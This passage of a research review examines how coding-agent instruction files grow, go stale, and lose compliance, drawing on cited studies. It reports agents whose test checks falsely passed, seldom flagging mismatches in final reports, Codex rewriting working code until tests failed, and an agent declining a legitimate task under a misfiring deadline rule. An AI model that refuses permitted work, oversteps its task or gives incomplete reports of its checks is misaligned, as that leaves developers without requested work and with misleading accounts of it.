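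Chakrabarti attributes the growth to forgetting. A developer can add a rule without understanding the others, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it was for. Someone who doesn't remember the reason can't check whether it still applies, and will usually leave the rule alone because deleting it might bring back a problem, while keeping it does no obvious harm.

The model expresses this as a chance of deletion that falls with age:

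h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

- *a* is the rule's age, counted in commits to the file.
- *h(a)* is the chance that a maintainer deletes the rule at age *a*, if it has lasted that long.
- *s* is the chance that the rule is unnecessary, so that a maintainer who knew its reason would delete it.
- *e^(−ba)* is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason. It starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero.
- *b* is the rate of forgetting.

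Chakrabarti estimates *b* at 0.222 from the deletion data. At that value, the chance of recovering a reason falls by about a fifth with each commit and halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222).

A rule survives to age a only if no commit up to then deletes it, so its chance of survival is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)). At the rate Chakrabarti estimates, the chance of deletion falls so quickly that later commits barely lower this product, and it levels off at 0.745. In the model, maintainers therefore never delete 74.5% of rules, and the file keeps growing by about three-quarters of what they add. If the chance of deletion stayed the same, the product would shrink toward zero and every rule would eventually be deleted.

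Suppose, for example, that maintainers add five rules at every commit, and that a new rule has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the next commit (*s* = 0.058). Chakrabarti gives *s* as 0.072 for the same curve because the fit starts one commit earlier. In one version, the chance stays at 5.8% for as long as the rule exists, and in the other it decays at the estimated rate.

| Commits | Rules in the file, constant chance | Rules in the file, decaying chance |
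|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 39 | 43 |
| 50 | 82 | 192 |
| 100 | 86 | 378 |
| 200 | 86 | 750 |

If a rule's chance of being deleted stays constant as it ages, deletions increase as the file grows. At 86 rules, maintainers delete 5.8%, or about five rules per commit, which offsets the five they add. If the chance falls with age, nearly all deletions are of recently added rules, and there are never more than a few of those. Deletions then level off at about 1.3 per commit, so the file grows by about 3.7 rules per commit indefinitely.

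The two columns are almost the same at four commits, and the average file in Cardoen and colleagues' dataset has had fewer versions than that. If the model is right, forgetting matters mainly in the minority of files with long histories.

### How well the explanation holds up

Chakrabarti argues that once the reasons for the rules are lost, safely pruning a file of n rules takes on the order of 2^n tests. Two rules may cover the same requirement, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both causes a failure. To be certain of finding the smallest file that works, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules, and 39 rules have about 550 billion combinations.

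That is a worst case, and a maintainer can shorten a file without finding the smallest possible version. They can remove one rule, run some tasks, put the rule back if the results get worse, and move on to the next, which takes 39 rounds for 39 rules. This also handles duplicates, because once one of the pair is gone, removing the other will cause a visible failure. Chakrabarti removed rules one at a time to find unnecessary ones in the reference prompts for a later experiment.

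Each round of testing still takes work, because models give different results on different runs, so every test needs repeating. A rule about database migrations also matters only in tasks that involve one. Deleting rules may well take enough effort to put people off, but that effort needn't grow exponentially.

The 74.5% figure is also easy to misread because it leaves out rewrites. When a rewrite removes a rule, Chakrabarti stops following it and doesn't count a deletion, reasoning that nobody judged that rule individually. This is reasonable for measuring how often people reconsider single rules, but the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of rules last forever. By the end of the recorded histories, about half of all the rules had disappeared, 34% in rewrites and 16% through smaller deletions.

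The data contain roughly one rewrite for every 18 ordinary commits, though only 640 of the 1,867 repositories had any rewrites. A file that someone occasionally cuts by three-quarters will shrink and regrow, which is the pattern Chakrabarti describes. The model's unlimited growth applies only between rewrites. It is unclear how much thought goes into a rewrite. A maintainer who removes 52 rules and writes 12 may have considered each rule, or may have asked an agent for a new file.

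The prediction of unlimited growth depends on how quickly the chance of deletion falls with age. Chakrabarti compared five curves, and the one used in the model fitted best, explaining 81.5% of the variation in deletion rates, compared with 29.1% for the second-best. The second-best curve also falls with age, but slowly enough that a file would eventually stop growing. The decline in deletion with age is well supported, since it remained when Chakrabarti changed the definition of a rewrite. The 3.1-commit half-life is less certain for any particular project, because the reported spread implies half-lives from about one commit to about eight in roughly two-thirds of repositories.

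None of this shows that forgetting is the cause. Chakrabarti observed deletions but did not ask maintainers what they remembered. The model calculates the chance of deletion by multiplying the chance that a rule is unnecessary by the chance that someone knows the reason for it, so a fall in either would produce the same curve.

If maintainers quickly delete their worst rules, the older rules that remain will be better on average, and maintainers would delete fewer of them even with perfect memory. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea, and it fitted the data very badly under the main method. Under an alternative method it did nearly as well as the forgetting explanation, accounting for 54.3% of the variation compared with 65.8%. Another test allowed for differences between files in how readily people delete rules, but not for differences between rules in the same file. Early deletion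 of bad rules therefore remains a plausible explanation. It would also fit with edits coming about a day apart, since a developer who writes five rules on Monday and deletes one on Tuesday may still be finishing a draft.

Other explanations fit the data less well. Older rules are less likely to be deleted, which is the opposite of what would happen if maintainers promptly removed stale rules. A file with twice as many rules has about 1.7 times as many deletions, but it would have no more if maintainers had a fixed amount of time for pruning. Each rule does get somewhat less attention in a larger file, but the chance of deletion falls with age even after adjusting for file size.

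The best field evidence that rules persist because people forget the reasons for them is that people delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's (uncertainty range 1.09 to 1.63). An author is more likely to remember why a rule exists, but may also feel freer to delete it. Files that record at least one reason have a third fewer rewrites, although careful teams might both explain their rules and keep their files in order. In Chakrabarti's experiment, models maintained shorter prompts when they could read notes on why each rule was there. This tests the explanation directly, but on small artificial tasks.

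The two available counts of rules that state a reason differ widely. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in 0.9% of rules. Zarzycki had a language model look for reasons in any wording, and it found none in 74.0% of rules, which leaves about a quarter with a reason. A maintainer can still read those reasons years later, so forgetting should affect these rules much less. A single rate of forgetting for all rules is therefore a simplification.

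### Mistakes prompt new rules

Forgetting might explain why rules stay, but not why people keep adding them. Cai and colleagues surveyed developers who had changed the rules files of AI code editors. The sample is small and self-selected, with 99 usable responses from 2,140 delivered invitations, and 43 of the responses came from China. When asked what prompts them to modify their rules, with more than one answer allowed, 77.78% chose correcting the AI's errors and 63.64% chose refining the wording.

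Asked how they create rules files, most developers in the survey (71.72%) said they generate rules with AI and then refine them. Nearly half (48.48%) said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake, and 38.38% said they copy and modify rules from other projects or templates. This last figure is far higher than the census's 3.4% for shared paragraphs, which excludes reworded copies.

The project histories differ from the survey on why rules change. Cai and colleagues identified a clear reason for 504 of the 1,540 changes. Only 32 of these (6.35%) corrected an AI error, while more than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background information. The difference may arise because the survey covered whether errors ever prompt a change, while the histories measure how often they do. Developers who add a rule after a frustrating session may also not mention the session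 in the commit message.

Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of changes to Copilot's instruction files came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. The timing suggests a response to errors, though some of these changes would have happened anyway.

When developers correct an error, they usually add a rule. In the project histories, 22 of the 32 corrections were additions, seven were modifications and three were deletions. Cai and colleagues describe the typical correction as a new prohibition, such as a line beginning "Do NOT". However, they treated a prohibition as one of the signs that a change was a correction, so the data can't independently show that developers prefer prohibitions.

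Only nine of the 504 changes removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers excluded deletions that had no clear explanation. Just 26 of the 296 deletions in the full set had an identifiable reason, compared with 478 of the 1,244 additions and modifications, so the next maintainer usually can't find out why a rule was deleted.

Instruction files tend to grow because an agent's mistakes are easy to notice and adding a rule feels like a repair. Anthropic encourages this response by advising developers to add a line after a repeated mistake. When a rule becomes unnecessary, nothing prompts the developer to remove it. The agent keeps behaving well, and the developer can't tell whether the rule is responsible.

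Developers may also see results from adding rules. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge whether project changes complied with 160 rules before and after developers added or modified those rules. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. Part of the increase may come from developers changing the code and the rule together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect on the agent. But the increase suggests why developers find adding rules worthwhile.

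Compliance was still well below 100%. If an agent repeats a mistake that a rule already covers, the developer may write a second, more forceful version and keep the first. Chakrabarti's model assumes that a failure can recur even when the right rule is in the file.

### Written rules in organizations

Chakrabarti borrowed the form of the model from research on written rules in companies, universities and government offices. As Chakrabarti summarizes this work, Zhou (1993) treated changes to a rule as chance events whose rate depends on the rule's age. Schulz (1998) found that organizations create new rules more slowly as the existing ones accumulate. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000) combined these ideas in *The Dynamics of Rules*, an account of how organizations create, revise and suspend rules. Chakrabarti added to the model the chance that anyone still knows the reason for a rule.

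Instruction files don't show the slowdown that Schulz found. In Chakrabarti's data, a file with twice as many rules receives about 10% more additions per commit. This may be because busy projects have both larger files and larger edits, but there is no sign that a long file discourages people from adding to it.

Several differences could explain this. A new rule in an organization often needs somebody's approval, whereas a developer can add one to an instruction file by typing a sentence or asking the agent to do it. An organization's rule may also solve the problem that led to it, while an agent can repeat a mistake despite the rule. Organizations often make a particular office responsible for a rule, so there is someone to ask about it. Across four formats, Shanto and colleagues found ownership or contact information in an average of only 18.8% of instruction files, and guidance on maintenance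 or when to update the file in 26.6%.

It may also be too early to see a slowdown. Organizations maintain their written rules for decades, and Claude Code has existed only since February 2025.

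## Rules that outlive their reasons

Instruction files are new, but some already contain stale rules. A rule can go stale when the code or the tools change, or when the model no longer makes the mistake that prompted the rule.

When the code changes, a rule may refer to something that has moved. The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a program for analyzing Python code, still gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for a group of tests that the maintainers moved to another folder in July 2026. When a tool changes, a rule may describe a workaround that nobody needs any more, like the startup scripts that printed AGENTS.md into Claude Code's context before Anthropic supported the file. A maintainer can find both problems by comparing the rules with the repository or the tool's documentation.

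A model upgrade can make a rule unnecessary without making its text look out of date. Suppose a team wrote "Double-check your answer" because an earlier model did careless work. The rule contains no path or version number that could be wrong, so it looks as valid after the upgrade as before. The team can only find out whether it still needs the rule by running the new model without it.

Published counts cover only text that no longer matches the code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Treude and Baltes ran a checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and flagged possible outdated references in 23.0% of them. The checker looks for names of code elements that no longer exist. It can't detect an outdated convention, and some of what it flags may be harmless.

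### Outdated commands and paths

Mehtiyev and colleagues measured how such lines affect coding agents. They took three stale lines from active open-source projects and had Claude Code fix 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed. They used two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
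|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line when it was relevant to the task. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so agents used the old command in nearly every run. No cog task required the moved file, so the zeros in that row don't show that outdated file locations are generally harmless.

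The agents fixed the bug in almost every run, whichever version of the line they had, but the stale test command disrupted their checks. The old folder no longer existed, so the command found no tests and failed. The agents had passed the output through another program to shorten it, which made the shell report success anyway. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix tested nothing, although Sonnet later ran real tests in all 40.

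Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale test command and 5.8 with the correct one. This exploratory result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Haiku showed no clear difference. Removing the stale line left Sonnet's average at 7.8 calls, because it then had to work out the test command itself.

Agents used an old path in 133 of the runs with a stale line, and only 21 of their final reports mentioned the mismatch. None of the reports suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. This is reasonable for an agent told to fix a bug, but the maintainer gets a working fix and usually no warning that the next session will have the same problem.

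### Outdated conventions

A stale convention can do more damage than a stale path, because an agent that follows it sees no error. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case from Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after its dashboard moved to version 19 of the React library, a skill file still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and contained an instruction for agents to skip React 19 patterns.

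To see which source agents follow, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print()` instead of logging. They had Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each. The new code matched the instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in only 4.2%.

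Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final reports but still mostly followed the instruction file. Codex mentioned the conflict in two reports. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, saying that agents should follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and should report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

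The experiment assumed that the file, not the code, was outdated. An agent that finds `print()` in the file and logging in the code can't tell whether the file is outdated or the team has just decided to switch to `print()`. In the second case, the added sentence would make the agent keep using the logging that the team wanted to drop.

### Six weeks of failures in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tracked the rules in a single repository from 4 September to 15 October 2026. The repository is a private collection of text files and small Python scripts that he uses for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines, so it differs from most software projects. Three agent tools edited it daily and shared one AGENTS.md file. His policy was to record every repeatable failure with the fix and the reason for it.

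He found 118 failures in these records and sorted them with the help of two language models. The largest category was stale documentation, with 48 failures. In another 20, an agent stated a wrong fact, and 14 were failures of the agent software or the model provider. Only four were rule violations.

Of the 48 failures from stale documentation, 35 come from 14 October, when he ran two audits of the whole repository. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, fewer than wrong facts. Those 35 statements had gone out of date earlier, but he logged them only when he ran the audits. He didn't search as hard for other kinds of failure, so the ledger can't show how often documentation went stale relative to them.

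Stale text kept coming back. On 24 September he added an automatic check for files that must change together. Outdated counts of skills and scripts turned up next, and he added checks for those on 3 October. Then he found references to scripts he had retired. Each check stopped the pattern he wrote it for, but statements that no check covered still went out of date.

He fixed 57 of the failures by correcting a document or record directly, 38 with code or configuration, and 23 by adding or editing a written rule. The instruction files grew as a result. AGENTS.md went from 916 words to 3,543 in the first two weeks, faster than the growth Chakrabarti measured across repositories. On 18 September he added a check that capped the file's size, and by the end of the study it had shrunk to 1,435 words.

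Much of the text had moved elsewhere. The total, including skills and the rule files in subdirectories, rose from 4,921 words at the start to a peak of 17,366 four days after the cap. A manual cleanup on 24 September cut it to 11,877, but it grew back to 15,122 over the next three weeks. The cap reduced the text that every session loads, but he had about three times as much rule text to keep correct as when he began.

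### How much stale text an audit finds

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a language model audit the documentation once a month, and he tested how many errors such audits catch. He copied the repository as it stood just before the October corrections, when it contained 47 stale statements that he later fixed, and planted 20 errors in the copy. Three models then audited the copy three times each.

| Model | Real stale statements found | Planted errors found |
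|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, but the audits missed many of the 47 stale statements. Combining Sonnet's three runs raised the share it found to 64%, and all nine audits missed 12 statements. The models did best when another current file contradicted the stale statement, finding 30 of 37 such statements in at least one run. They found two of the five that were detectable only from the version history.

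Even 50% may be an overestimate. An earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 statements, so the test favors errors that such models can detect. The gap between real and planted errors also suggests an overestimate, since testers tend to plant mistakes that clearly contradict something else, like a wrong file path.

A model doing an audit knows to look for outdated text, but in ordinary work it has to notice such text unprompted. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with an assistant's memories of its users. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but a good assistant should infer this before suggesting a commute.

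The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each comes with three questions:

- Does the user still cycle to work? (The model must recognize that the memory is outdated.)
- Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? (The model must reject the premise.)
- Can you suggest a commute for this week? (The model must apply the new fact without a hint.)

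The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Models often found the newer information but failed to act on it.

Chao and colleagues tested models from the time of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Their scenarios also exclude open contradictions, but a stale rule often openly contradicts the code. The score therefore doesn't predict how often a coding agent will miss a stale rule. Xu and Wu found that Claude Code reported nearly every conflict and followed the file anyway, which suggests that the problem isn't always a failure to notice.

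### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether his fixes were still needed. He chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. He then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
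| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Writing an em dash in a cover letter | Check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved notes with `git reset --hard` | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a quick task will take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

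The agent completed four of the five scenarios. In three of those, the old failure did not occur with or without the fix. In the fourth, the stale counts came back, and the check rejected the agent's commit and listed the wrong numbers, which the agent then corrected. The remaining run with that check produced no result because the agent declined the task.

The three clean scenarios are weaker evidence about written rules than the table suggests. The ban on em dashes was in the instructions in both copies, so that scenario tested only the check that enforces it. In the git scenario, the agent never tried the destructive command, so the hook had nothing to block. Of the completed scenarios, only the reversed decision removed a written rule. Without the rule, Sonnet 5.5 still read the newest log entry first in all three runs.

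Three runs are too few to rule the mistake out. A model that made it three times in ten would still avoid it in all three runs about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The replay also doesn't show that a better model explains the clean runs. The original failures happened with Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity, and he did not repeat the log task on an older model. The rebuilt task may also lack whatever triggered the mistake the first time.

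He repeated two of the scenarios on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated at least double the true time in two of three runs without the rule on estimates, and in two of three with it. The rule may never have worked, which would be a reason to delete it regardless of model upgrades.

The study's only author built the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the scenarios and settled the disagreements over coding. He describes the results as exploratory. They show that a maintainer can test an old rule cheaply, since the 30 sessions took ten minutes and about $3.55 of model use, but they don't show what share of old rules is unnecessary.

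### The deadline rule

The estimation scenario failed because of an unrelated rule. Under one of the repository's skills, the agent must stop and ask before doing nonessential technical work when a deadline is close. The repository copies came from past dates, but the agent read the current date, 19 October, from the computer's clock. Deadlines in the old files therefore looked close, and Sonnet 5.5 declined the requested task in all six runs.

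The agent followed the rule as written. The author had wanted the rule to protect him from distraction near a real deadline, but he didn't need that protection during an experiment on an old copy. Because a date triggered the rule, it took effect whether or not its purpose applied. The experiment was about a different rule, but this one removed one of the five scenarios from the results.

Sonnet 4.5 carried out the task in all six runs, Claude Sonnet 5 declined in all six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined in three of six. One rule in one repository is weak evidence, but the difference between the Claude models is consistent with vendors' reports that newer models act more readily on instructions that older ones ignored.

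### Instructions written for older models

A rule written for an older model may do nothing on a newer one, or it may push the newer model too far. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives an example of the second problem. Developers wrote lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier models didn't use their tools enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same wording can make them use a tool when they don't need it. Anthropic recommends plain wording such as "Use this tool when..." and warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" can also cause unnecessary tool use.

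According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, those steps can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI advises developers to reserve words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements without exceptions, such as safety rules, and to explain how to decide when a case calls for judgment.

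OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* directly mentions instruction files for a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in skills and AGENTS.md, and unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make it pause before the work is done. OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing these files. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise", because it finds that the model already writes more concisely by default.

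In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. One of the old rules told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for instance in complex code that needs a longer explanation. The new rule tells the model to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code.

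Shihipar reports no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations but gives no scores. This is the largest known tested removal of old instructions, and Anthropic wrote the text and could evaluate it at scale. The result doesn't show that a project can drop 80% of its CLAUDE.md, which may contain facts about the code that no model could guess. Most of the vendors' other recommendations come without figures, and Anthropic tells developers to test advice measured on one model before applying it to another.

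An instruction to verify work can be outdated for one model and recommended for another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove lines such as "double-check your answer" or "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a helper that the main agent starts), because Opus 5 already checks its own work and the extra instructions use more tokens without improving the result. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit instructions to verify the work at intervals with subagents. A team that uses both models on one project has a single CLAUDE.md, so both models get the same instructions about verification.

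## How the number and length of instructions affect compliance

A rule that is correct and still needed helps only if the agent follows it. Anthropic's 200-line guideline for CLAUDE.md is partly based on the idea that longer files reduce adherence, but an agent's instructions can be long in three ways, and most experiments test only one of them:

- The text may be long, measured in words or tokens.
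- Many rules may apply to the same piece of output.
- The session may be long, so that the agent has to keep following a rule over many steps.

A file's length, the number of rules it contains, the number relevant to a task, and how often they apply don't necessarily rise together. A team can double the length of its file by describing the architecture, without adding any rules. The median file in Chakrabarti's data ended up with 39 rules, but an agent fixing one function may need only five or six of them. A file with one rule can still be demanding if the rule applies to each of the twenty functions the agent writes in a session.

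### The chance of following every rule

The compliance rate is how often an agent follows a rule when it applies. Even if this rate is high for every rule, most outputs can still break at least one. If an agent follows each of *n* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p^n*. For 39 rules at 97%, that is 0.97^39, or about 30%. About 70% of outputs would therefore break at least one rule, even though the average output breaks only about one (39 × 0.03 = 1.17).

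| Compliance with each rule | Chance of following all 10 | Chance of following all 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 2% |
| 97% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Real rules also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested models on short programs with up to six style rules. When given one rule at a time, GPT-4o, now an old model, always added a license notice, indented correctly and wrote a docstring. It kept to the maximum line length 86.8% of the time and to the rule on variable-name length 79.4% of the time. Multiplying the paper's six single-rule rates gives a 68% chance of following all six rules, and the line-length and variable-name rules account for nearly all of the shortfall from 100%.

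Multiplying the compliance rates assumes that failures on different rules are independent, which is unrealistic for an instruction file. An agent that forgets to run the tests will also break a rule about reporting the test results. An agent with 97% compliance on each of 39 rules could follow every rule in anywhere from 0 to 97% of outputs. The rate is 97% if all its failures fall on the same outputs, and 0 if they are spread so widely that every output contains at least one. Compliance with each rule may also fall as a team adds more rules, and few outputs involve all 39.

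In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often models break different rules together. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types, and checked every rule with a program. Failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 (0 means unrelated, and 1 means that two rules always fail together). The rules that failed together depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentence count.

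An earlier version of Vasileva's study also included a task in which models selected objects from images according to several rules. The correlation in that task was 0.89, because a model that misread the scene broke most of the rules at once. An agent that misunderstands a coding task could fail in the same way.

### Tests with many rules at once

The best-known test of many simultaneous instructions is IFScale, introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). In it, 20 models wrote a business report that had to contain the exact words on a list, with each word counting as one instruction. The list grew from 10 words to 500, and at 500 the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more before declining, some models declined steadily from the start, and the weakest dropped quickly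 to between 7% and 15%.

Order mattered most in lists of about 150 to 200 words, where models were most likely to miss words near the end. Past 300 words, errors became more evenly spread. Moving important rules to the top might therefore help more with a moderately long list than with a very long one.

IFScale led to a rule of thumb that models can follow about 150 to 200 instructions. A developer at Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in May 2026. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that three of the original models performed much as they had in 2025. The newer models scored 100% on the 500-word list, so Arize built one with 10,000 words.

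On lists of up to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. On longer lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish the report, and Gemini often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning. The old limit is out of date for this task, though a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits about 50.

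A rule to include a particular word is unusually easy to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on a more varied set of rules. Five fixed rules set each essay's length, first word, closing sentence and number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule, based on 160 essays per figure.

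| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores fall faster than they would if the model followed each rule independently at a constant rate. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays. At the same reliability per rule, it would have followed all forty in about 77% (0.938^4), but it did so in 24%, even though the added rules were easier on average than the fixed five. Some of the drop may come from the task, since a short essay has limited room for dozens of required words.

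Eliav also varied the rules' format and placement. Writing them in Markdown instead of plain text gave no reliable advantage. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 5 to 7 points for two models, lowered it by 2 to 9 points for two others, and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. Harnesses differ in where they put project instructions, so the same file could work slightly better in one than in another, depending on the model.

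Vasileva's rules were even harder, such as avoiding a particular letter, keeping every word within a range of lengths, and making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 did best, but its success rate at following all the rules was below half with seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Asking a model to plan first didn't help, and letting it revise its answer or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

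The number of rules a model can follow depends on what they are. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words but often failed a set of seven stricter rules. A required word only has to appear once, while a rule about word length applies to every sentence. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules that a model had to track throughout its answer, and hardly fell for a ban on a single word. In an instruction file, "add a changelog entry" is closer to a required word, and "keep every function under 30 lines" is closer to a rule about word length.

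Compliance also depends on how often the rules apply. In Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), GPT-4o mini copied a text of random words while replacing some of them according to a list of rules. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the rules covered the whole text.

A compliance rate can also miss errors in which the model applies a rule to a word the rule doesn't cover. Kutomanov (2026) calls these "misfires" in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*. Dipankar Sarkar had found them in the earlier data, in answers that kept the original line structure. In two-thirds of the answers with misfires, the model had also made every required replacement, so those answers would score 100% for compliance. A coding agent could make the same mistake by applying a rule for public API handlers to a throwaway script.

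### File length in 1,650 Claude Code sessions

Advice to keep files short draws partly on older research into long contexts. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle. Newer models do better. In a second experiment, Eliav asked five models about facts in a made-up reference work, and all of them recalled at least 98% of the facts at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. Recall fell sharply for some models beyond that length, and Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% in one format at 128,000 tokens. Nine in ten projects in the census have less than about 4,000 tokens of instructions, well below the lengths at which recall fell.

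McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test whether the agent would apply a rule without being reminded of it, which is different from answering a question about a fact. The CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked all 16,050 functions from the sessions. Without the instruction file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so every such comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

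Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small TypeScript website template. The agent received one of five tasks, such as creating a button or building an analytics page. McMillan changed one feature of the instructions at a time and ran 50 sessions for each version. He filled the longer files with text he had written to resemble real project instructions.

| Feature varied | Versions | Compliance |
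|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
| Splitting of the instructions | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two nested files | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable, and neither was the effect of a contradictory instruction in a second file. There is fairly strong evidence that length made no difference. A separate Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favored no effect by about ten to one. For position and splitting, McMillan could rule out effects larger than about 6 percentage points but not smaller ones.

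The agent left out the marker about a third of the time, even though the rule was a single line that required no judgment. The task affected compliance much more than the file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent created a button and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also differed between models. With the same 250-line file, Sonnet 4.6 complied 67.7% of the time and Opus 4.6 complied 54.9% of the time.

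Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it had to run on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question instead of writing any code. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

In the experiment, making a file longer, up to 500 lines, didn't make Sonnet 4.6 less likely to follow one simple rule in it. McMillan didn't test files of several thousand lines, or rules that call for judgment, such as updating a migration whenever the schema changes.

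### Compliance over the course of a session

The clearest pattern in McMillan's data involved the number of functions the agent had written, not the layout of the files. Each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, where the odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it. For example, an agent that starts at 80% compliance has odds of 4 to 1. At that rate of decline, its odds would fall to about 2.2 to 1, or 69% compliance, after ten more functions, and its compliance would fall to 56% after twenty.

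The decline was less steady in practice. The odds fell by about 17% with each function for the analytics page and by 4% to 5% for the sidebar, but there was no overall decline for an authentication system. In sessions where the agent missed any markers, the median first omission came at the fourth function. The agent then added the marker to 55.0% of the remaining functions, so it hadn't simply lost the rule.

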